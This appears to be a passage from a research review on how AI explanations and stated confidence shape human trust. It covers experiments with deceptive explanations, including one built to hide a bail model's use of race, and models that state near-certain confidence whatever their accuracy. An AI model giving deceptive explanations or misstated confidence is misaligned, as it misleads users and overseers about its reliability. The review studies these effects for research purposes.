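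Instead, people who saw the charts stayed closer to the inaccurate scores than people who did not. The charts made little difference to how closely people followed the accurate scores. The effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis, although the researchers had noted in advance that explanations might convince people instead of informing them. Reported trust and ratings of the algorithm's competence hardly changed.

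Other experiments used false explanations. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 people rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements on a five-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true". An AI system then gave its verdict, and people could revise their ratings. The verdict was wrong about half the time. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw reasons for it written by the language model GPT-3. For a false headline about an "Abort-a-Palooza" by Planned Parenthood, the deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour with a stop in Raleigh.

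A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding deceptive reasons raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the reasons lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases the false reasons misled people further, but by less than half as much as the verdict alone.

The title's claim that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones is less secure. People changed their ratings more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones, but Danry and colleagues had not planned this comparison. It may also be unfair to the honest explanations, because someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it. The trivia materials also have problems. One statement the paper gives as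 an example of a deceptive explanation, that a plane's "black box" is painted bright orange, is true.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built a program for bail decisions that used race and gender to predict which defendants were risky. They then generated a false explanation that left out race and gender and instead used features that experts would want to see, such as earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the program if they saw this explanation than if they saw the program's actual rules. If 9.8 is a ratio of percentages, at most about 10% of those who saw the actual rules trusted the program.

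The misleading explanation was not arbitrary. Lakkaraju and Bastani designed it to have high fidelity, meaning that its rules give the same outputs as the program in most cases. In symbols,

fidelity = 1 − *L*(*E*, *B*)

where *L* is the average error when the explanation *E* is used to predict the outputs of the program *B*. They prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. Suppose a program calls defendants risky because of their race, and everyone of that race in the data lives in one district where nobody else lives. An explanation that mentions only the district would predict every output correctly and still hide the real reason. High fidelity in this sense does not make an explanation faithful.

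### Experiments in which bad explanations failed

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, found no case where explanations raised reported trust. Their analysis covers 286 people who sorted 15 tweets into offensive and inoffensive, then did so again with help from a classifier. The classifier was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. It highlighted either the four words that most influenced its output, four words chosen at random, or nothing. The influential words alone nearly always reproduced the classifier's output, so these highlights were much more faithful than the random ones. Afterwards, people answered a 19-item trust questionnaire.

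| Accuracy of the classifier | Trust with no highlights | Trust with influential words | Trust with random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The classifier's accuracy affected trust more than its explanations did. Random highlights reduced trust in the 76% accurate classifier, but faithful ones did not. Both kinds reduced trust in the 97% accurate classifier. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that even the faithful highlights disappointed people because they reflected statistical patterns rather than the reasons a person would give.

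People's behaviour did not match their reported trust. When the 97% classifier was wrong, people gave up a correct answer to follow it in 36% of possible cases with faithful highlights, 17% with random ones and 6% with none. But these percentages rest on very few decisions, because a classifier that accurate makes at most about one mistake in 15 tweets. With the 76% classifier, which made three or four mistakes per person, the figures were nearly equal (12%, 13% and 11% respectively).

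In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), written explanations with no basis in the system's reasoning did not increase reliance either. The researchers asked 80 people whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last in the contest, then showed them predictions from a supposed AI system that was right half the time. For half the participants, each prediction came with a paragraph by ChatGPT, which the researchers had told to base its reasoning on a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Seven of the 40 people with explanations switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without.

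Reported trust, by contrast, was slightly higher with explanations. On a scale from −2 to 2, the median was −0.22 with them and −0.55 without, but only 31 people filled in the trust questionnaire, and neither this difference nor the previous one was statistically significant. Most of those who commented on the explanations found them at least somewhat plausible. Nobody pointed out that some explanations praised the singer's delivery, although the AI had supposedly seen only the lyrics, the artist's name and the country.

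*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) separated two reasons an explanation might fail: it is unfaithful to the model, or it conflicts with what the reader knows. The researchers showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students images with highlighted regions, and asked whether they would recommend the model that had classified each image. The highlights fell on either a relevant or an irrelevant part of the image. A score beside the highlights, which the researchers had explained beforehand, indicated whether they were faithful to the model. All the models were imaginary, and the researchers told participants that each was 97% accurate.

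Doctors judging models that read chest X-rays recommended a model more strongly when its explanation highlighted the relevant part of the lung. On a scale from −2 to 2, this raised their recommendations by 1.81 points if the explanation was faithful and by 1.11 if it was not. Faithfulness had a smaller effect, raising recommendations by 0.82 points when the highlights were in the right place and by 0.11 when they were not, and neither of these increases passed the study's strict test for significance. One doctor wrote that what mattered was "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy", but highlights with a low faithfulness score gave little information about where the model had looked.

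Han and colleagues also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness. The evidence is weak, since only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant. In any case, ordinary users would not have a faithfulness score to rely on.

### What could reconcile the results

Most of these results make sense if bad explanations raise trust until people notice something wrong. Four random words highlighted in a tweet look like nonsense, and highlights outside the lungs look wrong to a doctor. By contrast, a sentence about what the algorithm needs looks like ordinary app text, and Lakkaraju and Bastani removed the features that experts would have objected to. Danry and colleagues found some evidence for this within a single experiment, where deceptive explanations were less effective at raising belief in false headlines when their reasons would not have supported the verdict even if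 true.

The flaws in Hunsicker and colleagues' bar charts were also visible, but only to someone who checked the charts against the CV. People apparently did not do this enough for the charts to help.

How sure people already are probably also matters. Most people have their own view of whether a tweet is offensive or a song is bad, and both of those experiments asked for participants' answers before showing the AI's. Participants may then have been reluctant to change their answers. Danry and colleagues also asked for a first answer, yet their participants changed their minds a good deal, perhaps because few people know whether an organisation announced a particular event. An explanation that supplies apparent facts has more influence on people who lack the knowledge to dispute them.

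Reported trust and behaviour can diverge, as *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) points out, but this explains less than one might expect because they diverged in opposite directions in these experiments. The bar charts changed how closely people followed wrong scores without changing reported trust, while the Eurovision explanations were associated with slightly higher reported trust and slightly less switching. With so few people and decisions, some of this is probably noise.

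The experiments also had different baselines. Eiband and colleagues compared empty explanations with no explanation, so their result suggests that an empty explanation can create trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani compared a false explanation with a true one, which showed that the program used race. Their result shows that a false explanation can prevent justified distrust, but not that it creates more trust than no explanation would.

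### Why explanations persuade

Langer's explanation of the copying-machine experiment was that people act mindlessly when little is at stake. They agree out of habit when given a reason, without considering what it is. The main evidence is that the effect of empty reasons depended on the size of the favour. Papenmeier and colleagues report that when the researcher wanted to copy 20 pages, people were more likely to agree if given an informative reason than an empty one. Valerie Folkes published a partial replication, *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, in 1985, so the explanation was in dispute within a few years.

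If Langer was right, placebic explanations should work better in a diet app than in a clinic. Eiband and colleagues chose a low-risk app for this reason and proposed testing medical decisions next. But people can ignore explanations even when the stakes are high. Rosenbacke describes interviews by Mohammad Naiseh and colleagues with physicians and pharmacists who worked with cancer drugs and sometimes skipped explanations that seemed redundant or took too long to read. In the same team's later study of 41 practitioners, explanations made participants more inclined to accept recommendations but did not help them identify the incorrect ones.

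People may also have a sensible reason to trust a system more simply because it gives an explanation. Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that users take the explanation as a sign that the designers tried to be transparent, and therefore as evidence that the system is trustworthy. This is often a fair inference between people, because someone who gives reasons invites others to check them. It is much weaker when software attaches an explanation to every output, because the bad outputs then look as open as the good ones. Such signs can still strongly affect trust. In a Vienna project that Atf and Lewis describe, residents trusted a carbon footprint calculator largely because they believed that researchers, not a company, had made it. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation had little effect.

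Explanations may also raise confidence by making people feel that they understand more than they do. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They found that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices such as zips, and lower their estimates after trying to explain how the devices work. Something similar may happen with AI. In Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, the bar charts raised people's ratings of their own understanding from 2.58 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, but did not help them detect wrong scores. In the diet-app study, eight of the ten people with placebic explanations felt that they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six of the ten with real explanations and two of the ten with none. Neither study asked people to explain the system afterwards, which would have tested the illusion directly.

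People may also prefer more detailed explanations even when the detail isn't useful, but these studies give little evidence of it. The real explanations in the diet app were longer and more specific than the placebic ones, and six people who saw them strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three in the placebic group. That difference is small, and the extra detail was real information, so it is poor evidence that people like detail for its own sake. Naiseh and colleagues' clinicians skipped long explanations, which counts against a general preference for detail. Length can't easily explain Danry and colleagues' results either, because their honest and deceptive explanations did not differ detectably in word count.

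There is better evidence that explanations raise confidence when they match what people already believe. The doctors in Han and colleagues' study favoured models whose highlights matched their knowledge of the lungs, even when the score beside the highlights indicated that they were unfaithful. Pafla and colleagues suspected the same bias when people preferred human-made highlights to those computed from the model. A doctor who sees highlights in the wrong place has good reason to worry about the model, but it is a mistake to treat highlights in the right place as equally informative, since a designer may have chosen the explanation method because it produces them.

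Knowledge of the subject may not protect people from this mistake. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who said they knew more about a false headline's topic believed it more after a deceptive explanation. They rated their own knowledge, so they may have been overconfident rather than well informed. The bail experiment is less open to this objection because its participants were experts, and their expectations made them easy to mislead. Lakkaraju and Bastani's method for producing convincing false explanations needs access to the program's outputs and lists of the features experts hope to see and those they would object to.

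## The confidence an agent expresses

A language model that explains why a mole looks like a melanoma may also say that the diagnosis is clear, or print "95%" beside it. A doctor in a hurry could act on that figure without reading the reasons if it were reliable. But the figure is only one of three kinds of confidence involved, and they can differ a lot.

### Three quantities

Model confidence is the probability of being right that researchers can read from the model itself. A language model works by assigning probabilities to possible next pieces of text. For a multiple-choice question, researchers take the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to one. If *ℓₖ* is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to option *k*, its confidence in A is

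*p*(A) = exp(*ℓ*_A) / Σ exp(*ℓₖ*)

For an open question, researchers can ask the model whether its own answer is true or false and compare the probabilities of the two replies. Users normally don't see these probabilities. They see expressed confidence, which is the certainty in the model's words, tone or stated percentages. They form their own confidence in the model from this and whatever else they know.

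Suppose a model answers 50 easy and 50 hard questions about medicines.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Model confidence | 85% | 50% | 67.5% |
| Expressed confidence | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Users' confidence in the model | 82% | 78% | 80% |

The model's internal confidence is a little too high, but it falls by 35 points on the hard questions, nearly as much as accuracy does. Users can't see this drop because the model sounds equally sure of every answer. They sensibly discount the 95% confidence it expresses, which leaves their own confidence about right on the easy questions but far too high on the hard ones.

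### What people infer from a model's explanations

Steyvers and colleagues compared models' confidence in their answers with users' confidence in the same answers, then varied how confident the models' explanations sounded. In their main experiments, 301 participants each judged 40 answers from a language model. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Participants read each question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

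In the table, the first number in each cell is calibration error (lower is better) and the second is the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the results when the wording matched the model's confidence.

| Model | Model confidence | People reading default explanations | People reading matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 / 0.75 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.15 / 0.69 |
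| PaLM 2 | 0.15 / 0.75 | 0.29 / 0.60 | 0.23 / 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 / 0.78 | 0.17 / 0.59 | 0.11 / 0.69 |

The models therefore held information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their default explanations conveyed little of it. On the exam questions, people mostly erred by being too confident.

The choice of questions may explain some of this overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions from across the range of model confidence, which made the set harder than usual for two of the models. GPT-4o mini was right on 85% of a larger sample of trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment. Participants who expected its usual performance would have looked overconfident. But people's calibration error was highest for PaLM 2, which was about as accurate on the chosen questions as on the full set. Expecting the usual accuracy also wouldn't explain why people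 were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

For the altered explanations, the researchers told the models to write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure. Some explanations were long, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, some were short (24 to 34 words), and some were only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." People's confidence followed the wording closely. It also rose with length, although the area under the curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the bare sentence. Compared with the diet-app study, this is better evidence that people find longer explanations more convincing even when the extra text doesn't help them judge the answer.

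Participants saw all three wordings whatever the model's confidence, so none of them used a system that matched its wording to its confidence. The researchers simulated the match afterwards by keeping only the ratings where wording and confidence agreed. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" explanations when model confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" ones between 65% and 75%, and "sure" ones above that. They chose these thresholds to give the best scores, so the table shows something close to the best case. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, the GPT-3.5 figures were 0.20 and 0.65, which is still better than with default explanations.

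The models also gave reasons for doubt when instructed to. In one question, a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the two then have the same velocity. When told to explain why it was not sure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. Expressed confidence can therefore match model confidence well even when the reasons given for it are nonsense. Matching the wording to model confidence also did not make participants' own answers more accurate.

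Steyvers and colleagues offer two conjectures about why default explanations sound confident. The first is that developers train models on people's preferences between responses, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. The second is that a model that has already written an answer may then produce whatever text best fits it, much as people emphasize the merits of a choice after making it.

### How well newer models state their confidence

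The models in that experiment are several generations old. Newer ones vary widely, and the best of them state their confidence fairly well on short questions. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and asked for a percentage with each answer. They included questions that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The measure was the Brier score,

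*B* = (1/*n*) Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

where *pᵢ* is the stated probability and *yᵢ* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and honestly says 25% every time will average 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. One was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right 69% of the time but scored 0.213. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a recent small model, at 0.367, so a newer model's confidence is not necessarily a better guide to its accuracy.

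Longer tasks give a less flattering picture. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models answer 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents, three times each. The models saw either only the relevant documents or the whole set. Averaging the published confidence bands gives these figures for two of them:

| Model | Documents | Average stated confidence | Answers that were right |
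|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Relevant only | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Whole set | 97.7% | 78.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Relevant only | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Whole set | 88.2% | 80.5% |

When given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated a confidence between 90% and 100% for all 123 of its answers. This is close to the constant 95% in the worked example, and it gives a user almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones. The true gaps between confidence and accuracy are probably smaller than the reported ones, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers over their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Across all six models in the study, 72% of the answers marked wrong had a stated confidence of at least 80%, but a provisional regrading lowered that share to about half.

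Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found nearly the opposite pattern, with confidence estimates that were far too high but still informative. In August 2026 they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. It had to state its chance for each one before trying. The researchers removed 13 unsuitable conjectures. For the remaining 87, the model's average estimate was 61.7%, and it settled nine, or 10.3%.

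The model's estimates still had an area under the curve of 0.71. It solved four of the 17 conjectures it gave at least a 75% chance, and five of the other 70. A mathematician deciding which conjectures to give computing time could use such a ranking, although with only nine successes the area's standard error is about 0.1. The list also exaggerates the model's overconfidence, because choosing problems for their high estimates tends to select overestimates, but this probably explains only part of the 51-point gap.

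Two other papers compare the confidence a model states with what researchers can measure inside it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that, on questions with ten options, small open models stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above the probabilities they assigned to their answers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found two directions in a model's internal numbers, meaning patterns that strengthen or weaken as some property changes. One tracked whether the answer was likely to be right, and the other tracked the confidence the model put into words. The two directions barely overlapped (their cosine similarity was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction). Adjusting the second to match the first cut calibration error by a factor of four to seven. So the overconfidence comes at least partly from how models report their confidence,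 and developers with access to a model's internals can reduce it.

### What users do with a confidence figure

The clearest comparison between confidence scores and explanations predates chatbots. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a prediction, then chose between their own and the model's. Half also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were accurate.

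When participants saw the model's confidence scores, they chose its prediction considerably more often if its confidence was above 80%. Without the scores, they chose it about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. The scores had this effect even on participants who had to decide whether to hand the decision to the model without seeing its prediction.

Another nine people saw a bar chart of how much each attribute, such as age or occupation, contributed to the prediction. Zhang and colleagues had hoped that the charts would look mixed in uncertain cases and so make people more cautious. These participants relied on the model no more selectively than people who saw neither charts nor scores. Nine people are too few to show that the charts had no effect, although groups of that size were enough to reveal the effect of the scores.

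The confidence scores didn't make the final decisions more accurate. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the cases that were hard for the model were hard for them too. When a low score gave them reason to doubt the model, they had no better answer of their own. Steyvers and colleagues encountered the same problem. A doctor with information the program lacks might do better.

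The participants in that experiment had a definition of the score and 20 practice cases with feedback, but chatbot users usually have neither. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users and found that they understood "confidence" in several incompatible ways. Some took it to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

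Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 American adults one chatbot answer each, about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. For roughly 4,100 of them, the experimenters added a sign of high or low confidence, regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Right answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The assigned confidence therefore affected ratings as much as correctness did, even though the wrong dose was five times too high. Both effects were small, perhaps because people saw only a single screenshot and had no reason to care about the answer.

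### After a confident mistake

When participants learned that an answer was wrong, their trust in the chatbot fell by 1.4 points on average, and it fell more after high-confidence labels than after low-confidence ones. Warren and colleagues interpret this as people judging confident errors especially harshly, but participants who saw high confidence also started out more favourable, so their trust had more room to drop.

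*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) avoids some of that difficulty by following people over time in a betting game. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated system, each with a confidence score. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the truth. The questions had fictional premises, so participants could base their judgements only on the score. For one group, the eleventh to fifteenth answers were all wrong but had scores of 70% or more.

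Afterwards this group bet about 5 cents per question and judged 78% of answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that saw no such errors. A single confident error had no clear effect. Three lowered bets by about 0.8 cents and five by 1.4, while seven or nine lowered them no further than five did. Underconfident answers, which were right but had very low scores, hurt trust less than confident errors but cost participants almost as much money. Average winnings per question were 5.2 cents with no bad scores, 4.2 after five underconfident answers and 4.0 after five confident errors.

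The loss of trust did harm because the scores were otherwise so informative. Dhuliawala and colleagues call the ordinary answers calibrated, but their procedure gave right answers scores between 45% and 85% and wrong ones scores between 20% and 55%. A right answer therefore outscored a wrong one about 96% of the time, far more often than in any real model discussed here, and every ordinary answer that scored above 55% was right. After just five bad scores, people no longer made full use of the scores, even though every later one followed the old pattern.

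People treat human advisers similarly. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. In one of the experiments, as described in The Psychologist, participants read testimony from two witnesses to a car accident and at first believed the confident one more. After learning that both had been mistaken about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the less confident witness more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain that people assume confidence is a valid cue until they learn how well a speaker's confidence matches the facts. People seem to acquire this skill. According to *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited badly calibrated speakers, but children of five and six did not.

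This habit protects people only if they find out about the errors. A court may expose a witness's mistake, and the betting game revealed the truth after every question. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose may never learn that the answer was wrong, and will go on assuming that its confidence is a sign of accuracy.

### Whether stated confidence can replace an explanation

A good confidence figure can replace an explanation when users only need to decide whether to accept an answer, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiment it worked better than an explanation for that purpose. The figure doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it is higher for right answers and users know how often answers with similar figures have been right. On the conjectures, an estimate between 80% and 89% corresponded to about a 38% chance of success (three out of eight), and a mathematician who knew this could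 correct for it. Such a correction can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones if a model reports 98% confidence in nearly everything.

Without a track record to check it against, a stated confidence of 95% helps users no more than a persuasive paragraph would. The figure is a report about the model, and it can be as unfaithful as any other. It is also harder to question than an argument, which a reader can search for flaws.

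Even an accurate confidence figure leaves out the reasons for an answer, which matter when circumstances change. The program that recognised one hospital's label on chest X-rays might report 95% confidence at that hospital and be right 95% of the time. Doctors elsewhere would know not to rely on the program if its explanation mentioned the label, but the percentage alone would give them no reason for doubt when they installed it. A single percentage for a whole answer also cannot show which parts to check. Sánchez describes an exchange in which Claude Fable 5 gave accurate tables of results alongside invented claims about how the study worked, all in the same assured tone.

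In *Trust in Transparency*, Sunny (2025) interviewed only seven people about a loan-decision system. One asked whether the confidence level was for the result or the explanation, and another asked what it meant if the confidence was high and the explanation was bad. It could mean that the system has good reasons that are described wrongly in the explanation, or that it relies on a bad reason that has usually worked so far, and the confidence level would be the same in both cases.

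## How people respond to language models' explanations

When users can't check a chatbot's answer any other way, its explanation is most of the evidence they have. Researchers mostly find that people accept more of a chatbot's answers when it explains them. It is less clear whether the additional answers they accept tend to be correct.

### Explanations and links

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. With each question, participants saw a response that the researchers had prepared in advance and attributed to a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, half came with a paragraph of explanation, and half came with three web links, in every combination. Participants could open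 the links but not search the web themselves, and the researchers did not tell them during the task which answers were right.

The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta and the resulting likelihood ratios. A ratio of 1 means that agreement is no evidence that the answer is right.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
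|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

The first ratio is below 1 because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. Theta's wrong answers therefore often matched what people already believed.

Averaged over responses with and without links, explanations raised acceptance by about nine percentage points for right answers and seven for wrong ones. They also made people more confident in their final answers. When there were no links, participants rated explanations of right and wrong answers almost equally on how well they justified the answer (averages of 5.52 and 5.51 on a seven-point scale), so people could not use this impression to tell whether an answer was right.

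The test may have been unusually hard, because Kim and colleagues got the wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct. A model that makes a mistake unprompted might produce a less convincing explanation. However, they found these explanations similar to what ChatGPT wrote when they asked only the question.

Links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by ten points without an explanation and by about six with one, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open any. Some of that gap may exist because careful people are more likely to open links. The links were all genuine and mostly accurate, which is not true of every chatbot's sources. Kim and colleagues warn that bad links could make a wrong answer look more credible.

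The best combination of links and explanations depends on how accurate the chatbot is. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and people were right most often with links alone (52.6%, against 51.5% with links and explanations). If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would have been right about 74% of the time with both and 69% with links alone.

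Some explanations contradicted the answers they came with. Theta wrongly answered yes to the question about Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which makes Brazil's share slightly less than half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with an inconsistent explanation and 83.3% with a consistent one. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could highlight such inconsistencies for users.

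However, only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained an inconsistency, so the finding is based on three questions that people may have found easier anyway. All three explanations also included the fact a reader needed to answer correctly. Participants may have been responding to that fact, and an inconsistency that didn't reveal the right answer might have helped them less.

### Reasoning traces on problems people can't solve

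Anyone who noticed the population figures could check Theta's answer with simple arithmetic. Palod and colleagues wanted problems that participants could rarely check, so they used mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They recruited high school graduates and assigned 25 to each of five groups. Each person judged whether eight answers by the model DeepSeek-R1 were correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Four of the eight answers were right.

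One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw the model's full reasoning traces, and a third saw another model's summaries of those traces. The fourth group saw one-sided explanations, which the researchers produced by giving a different model, DeepSeek-V3, the problem and the answer and telling it to explain why the answer was correct. The fifth group saw DeepSeek-V3's arguments for and against each answer.

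The likelihood ratios and sensitivities below follow from the published acceptance rates.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio | Sensitivity (*d*′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 0.44 |
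| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues' abstract calls reasoning traces and post hoc explanations "persuasive but not informative" and says they increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. The table does not support this for traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Traces rank first by sensitivity and a close second by likelihood ratio, behind the arguments for and against. The description fits one-sided explanations a little better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, but they raised acceptance of right answers by much more (13.6 points).

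Palod and colleagues report that traces and post hoc explanations increased false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But in their data, false trust was 47.3% among people who saw only the answer and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other groups. They acknowledge that the answer-only group had the highest rate, and attribute it to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. They also say that only the arguments for and against led people both to accept more right answers and to reject more wrong ones than the answer-only group did, but the summaries did this too, by a smaller margin.

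All of these comparisons are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers. A difference of seven points, such as the fall from 54.2% to 46.9%, could easily be due to chance. Compared with bare answers, there is stronger evidence that traces helped people accept right answers than that they helped people tell right from wrong. The experiment therefore can't rank the kinds of explanation, but it gives little reason to think that traces are uninformative. They were not very informative, though, since 58% of the answers people accepted after reading a trace were right, compared with half of all the answers.

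Explanations seem to have helped mainly participants who did not already know the answer. When participants thought they might solve a problem given more time, they correctly judged 47.4% of answers given without an explanation, 61.0% of those with one-sided explanations and 61.7% of those with traces. When they said they couldn't solve it, the gains were smaller (46.7%, 51.2% and 58.9%). When they said they knew the answer immediately, they did best without an explanation (80.0%), although such cases were rare.

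Palod and colleagues also asked whether the text had helped people understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the arguments for and against, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. The one-sided explanations came from a different model, which had seen the answer but not the trace. Traces are often unfaithful, but the first model did write them on its way to the answer. Raw traces are long and repetitive and often backtrack, so a tidy paragraph written afterwards is much easier to follow.

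People often take a language model's explanation as a report of how it found its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine of them treated its explanations as more or less faithful reports of this kind. Some took the step-by-step layout as a sign that the explanations were faithful. Several participants who knew more about language models rejected the idea.

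The messiness of traces may even have helped readers judge whether the model was right. Based on calculations from the percentages that Palod and colleagues published, the model was right about 55% of the time when people found a trace helpful and about 44% of the time when they did not. For one-sided explanations, the figures are about 51% and 47%. This may be because a confused trace shows the reader that the model had trouble with the problem, whereas a model told to defend an answer writes an equally neat defence of a wrong one. The samples are too small to be sure of this.

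### Which flaws readers notice

Readers can learn from a bad explanation only if they notice that it is bad. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Eunkyu Park and colleagues planted flaws in a model's reasoning to see which ones people would find. Each of the 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, the model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The reasoning had either no planted flaws or one of three kinds: a missing necessary step, a contradiction between steps, or an added detail that was not in the picture or the text.

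Participants reported an error in 69.0% of the cases with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with a missing step. They also reported one in 15.5% of the cases without planted flaws, so the true detection rate for missing steps is below 39.4%. A missing step is harder to notice than a contradiction because it isn't in the text. Park and colleagues add that readers may have thought some missing steps too obvious to mention, in which case leaving them out was hardly an error.

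Omissions matter because they seem to be common. When GPT-5.2 checked unedited reasoning from six models, it found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the texts, depending on the model. Experiments with planted hints suggest that unfaithful reasoning traces also often leave out something that affected the answer.

Participants also rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system on seven-point scales. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.82, which Park and colleagues interpret as a sign that trust mainly reflects agreement, but two similar scales answered one after the other would probably be strongly correlated anyway. The ratings are more informative when broken down by verdict, which matched the benchmark's label for the situation in half the cases and contradicted it in the other half.

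| Verdict | Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the label | No planted flaw | 4% | 5.86 | 4.45 |
| Matches the label | Contradiction | 55% | 4.62 | 3.10 |
| Contradicts the label | No planted flaw | 27% | 2.54 | 1.97 |
| Contradicts the label | Contradiction | 82% | 2.45 | 1.55 |

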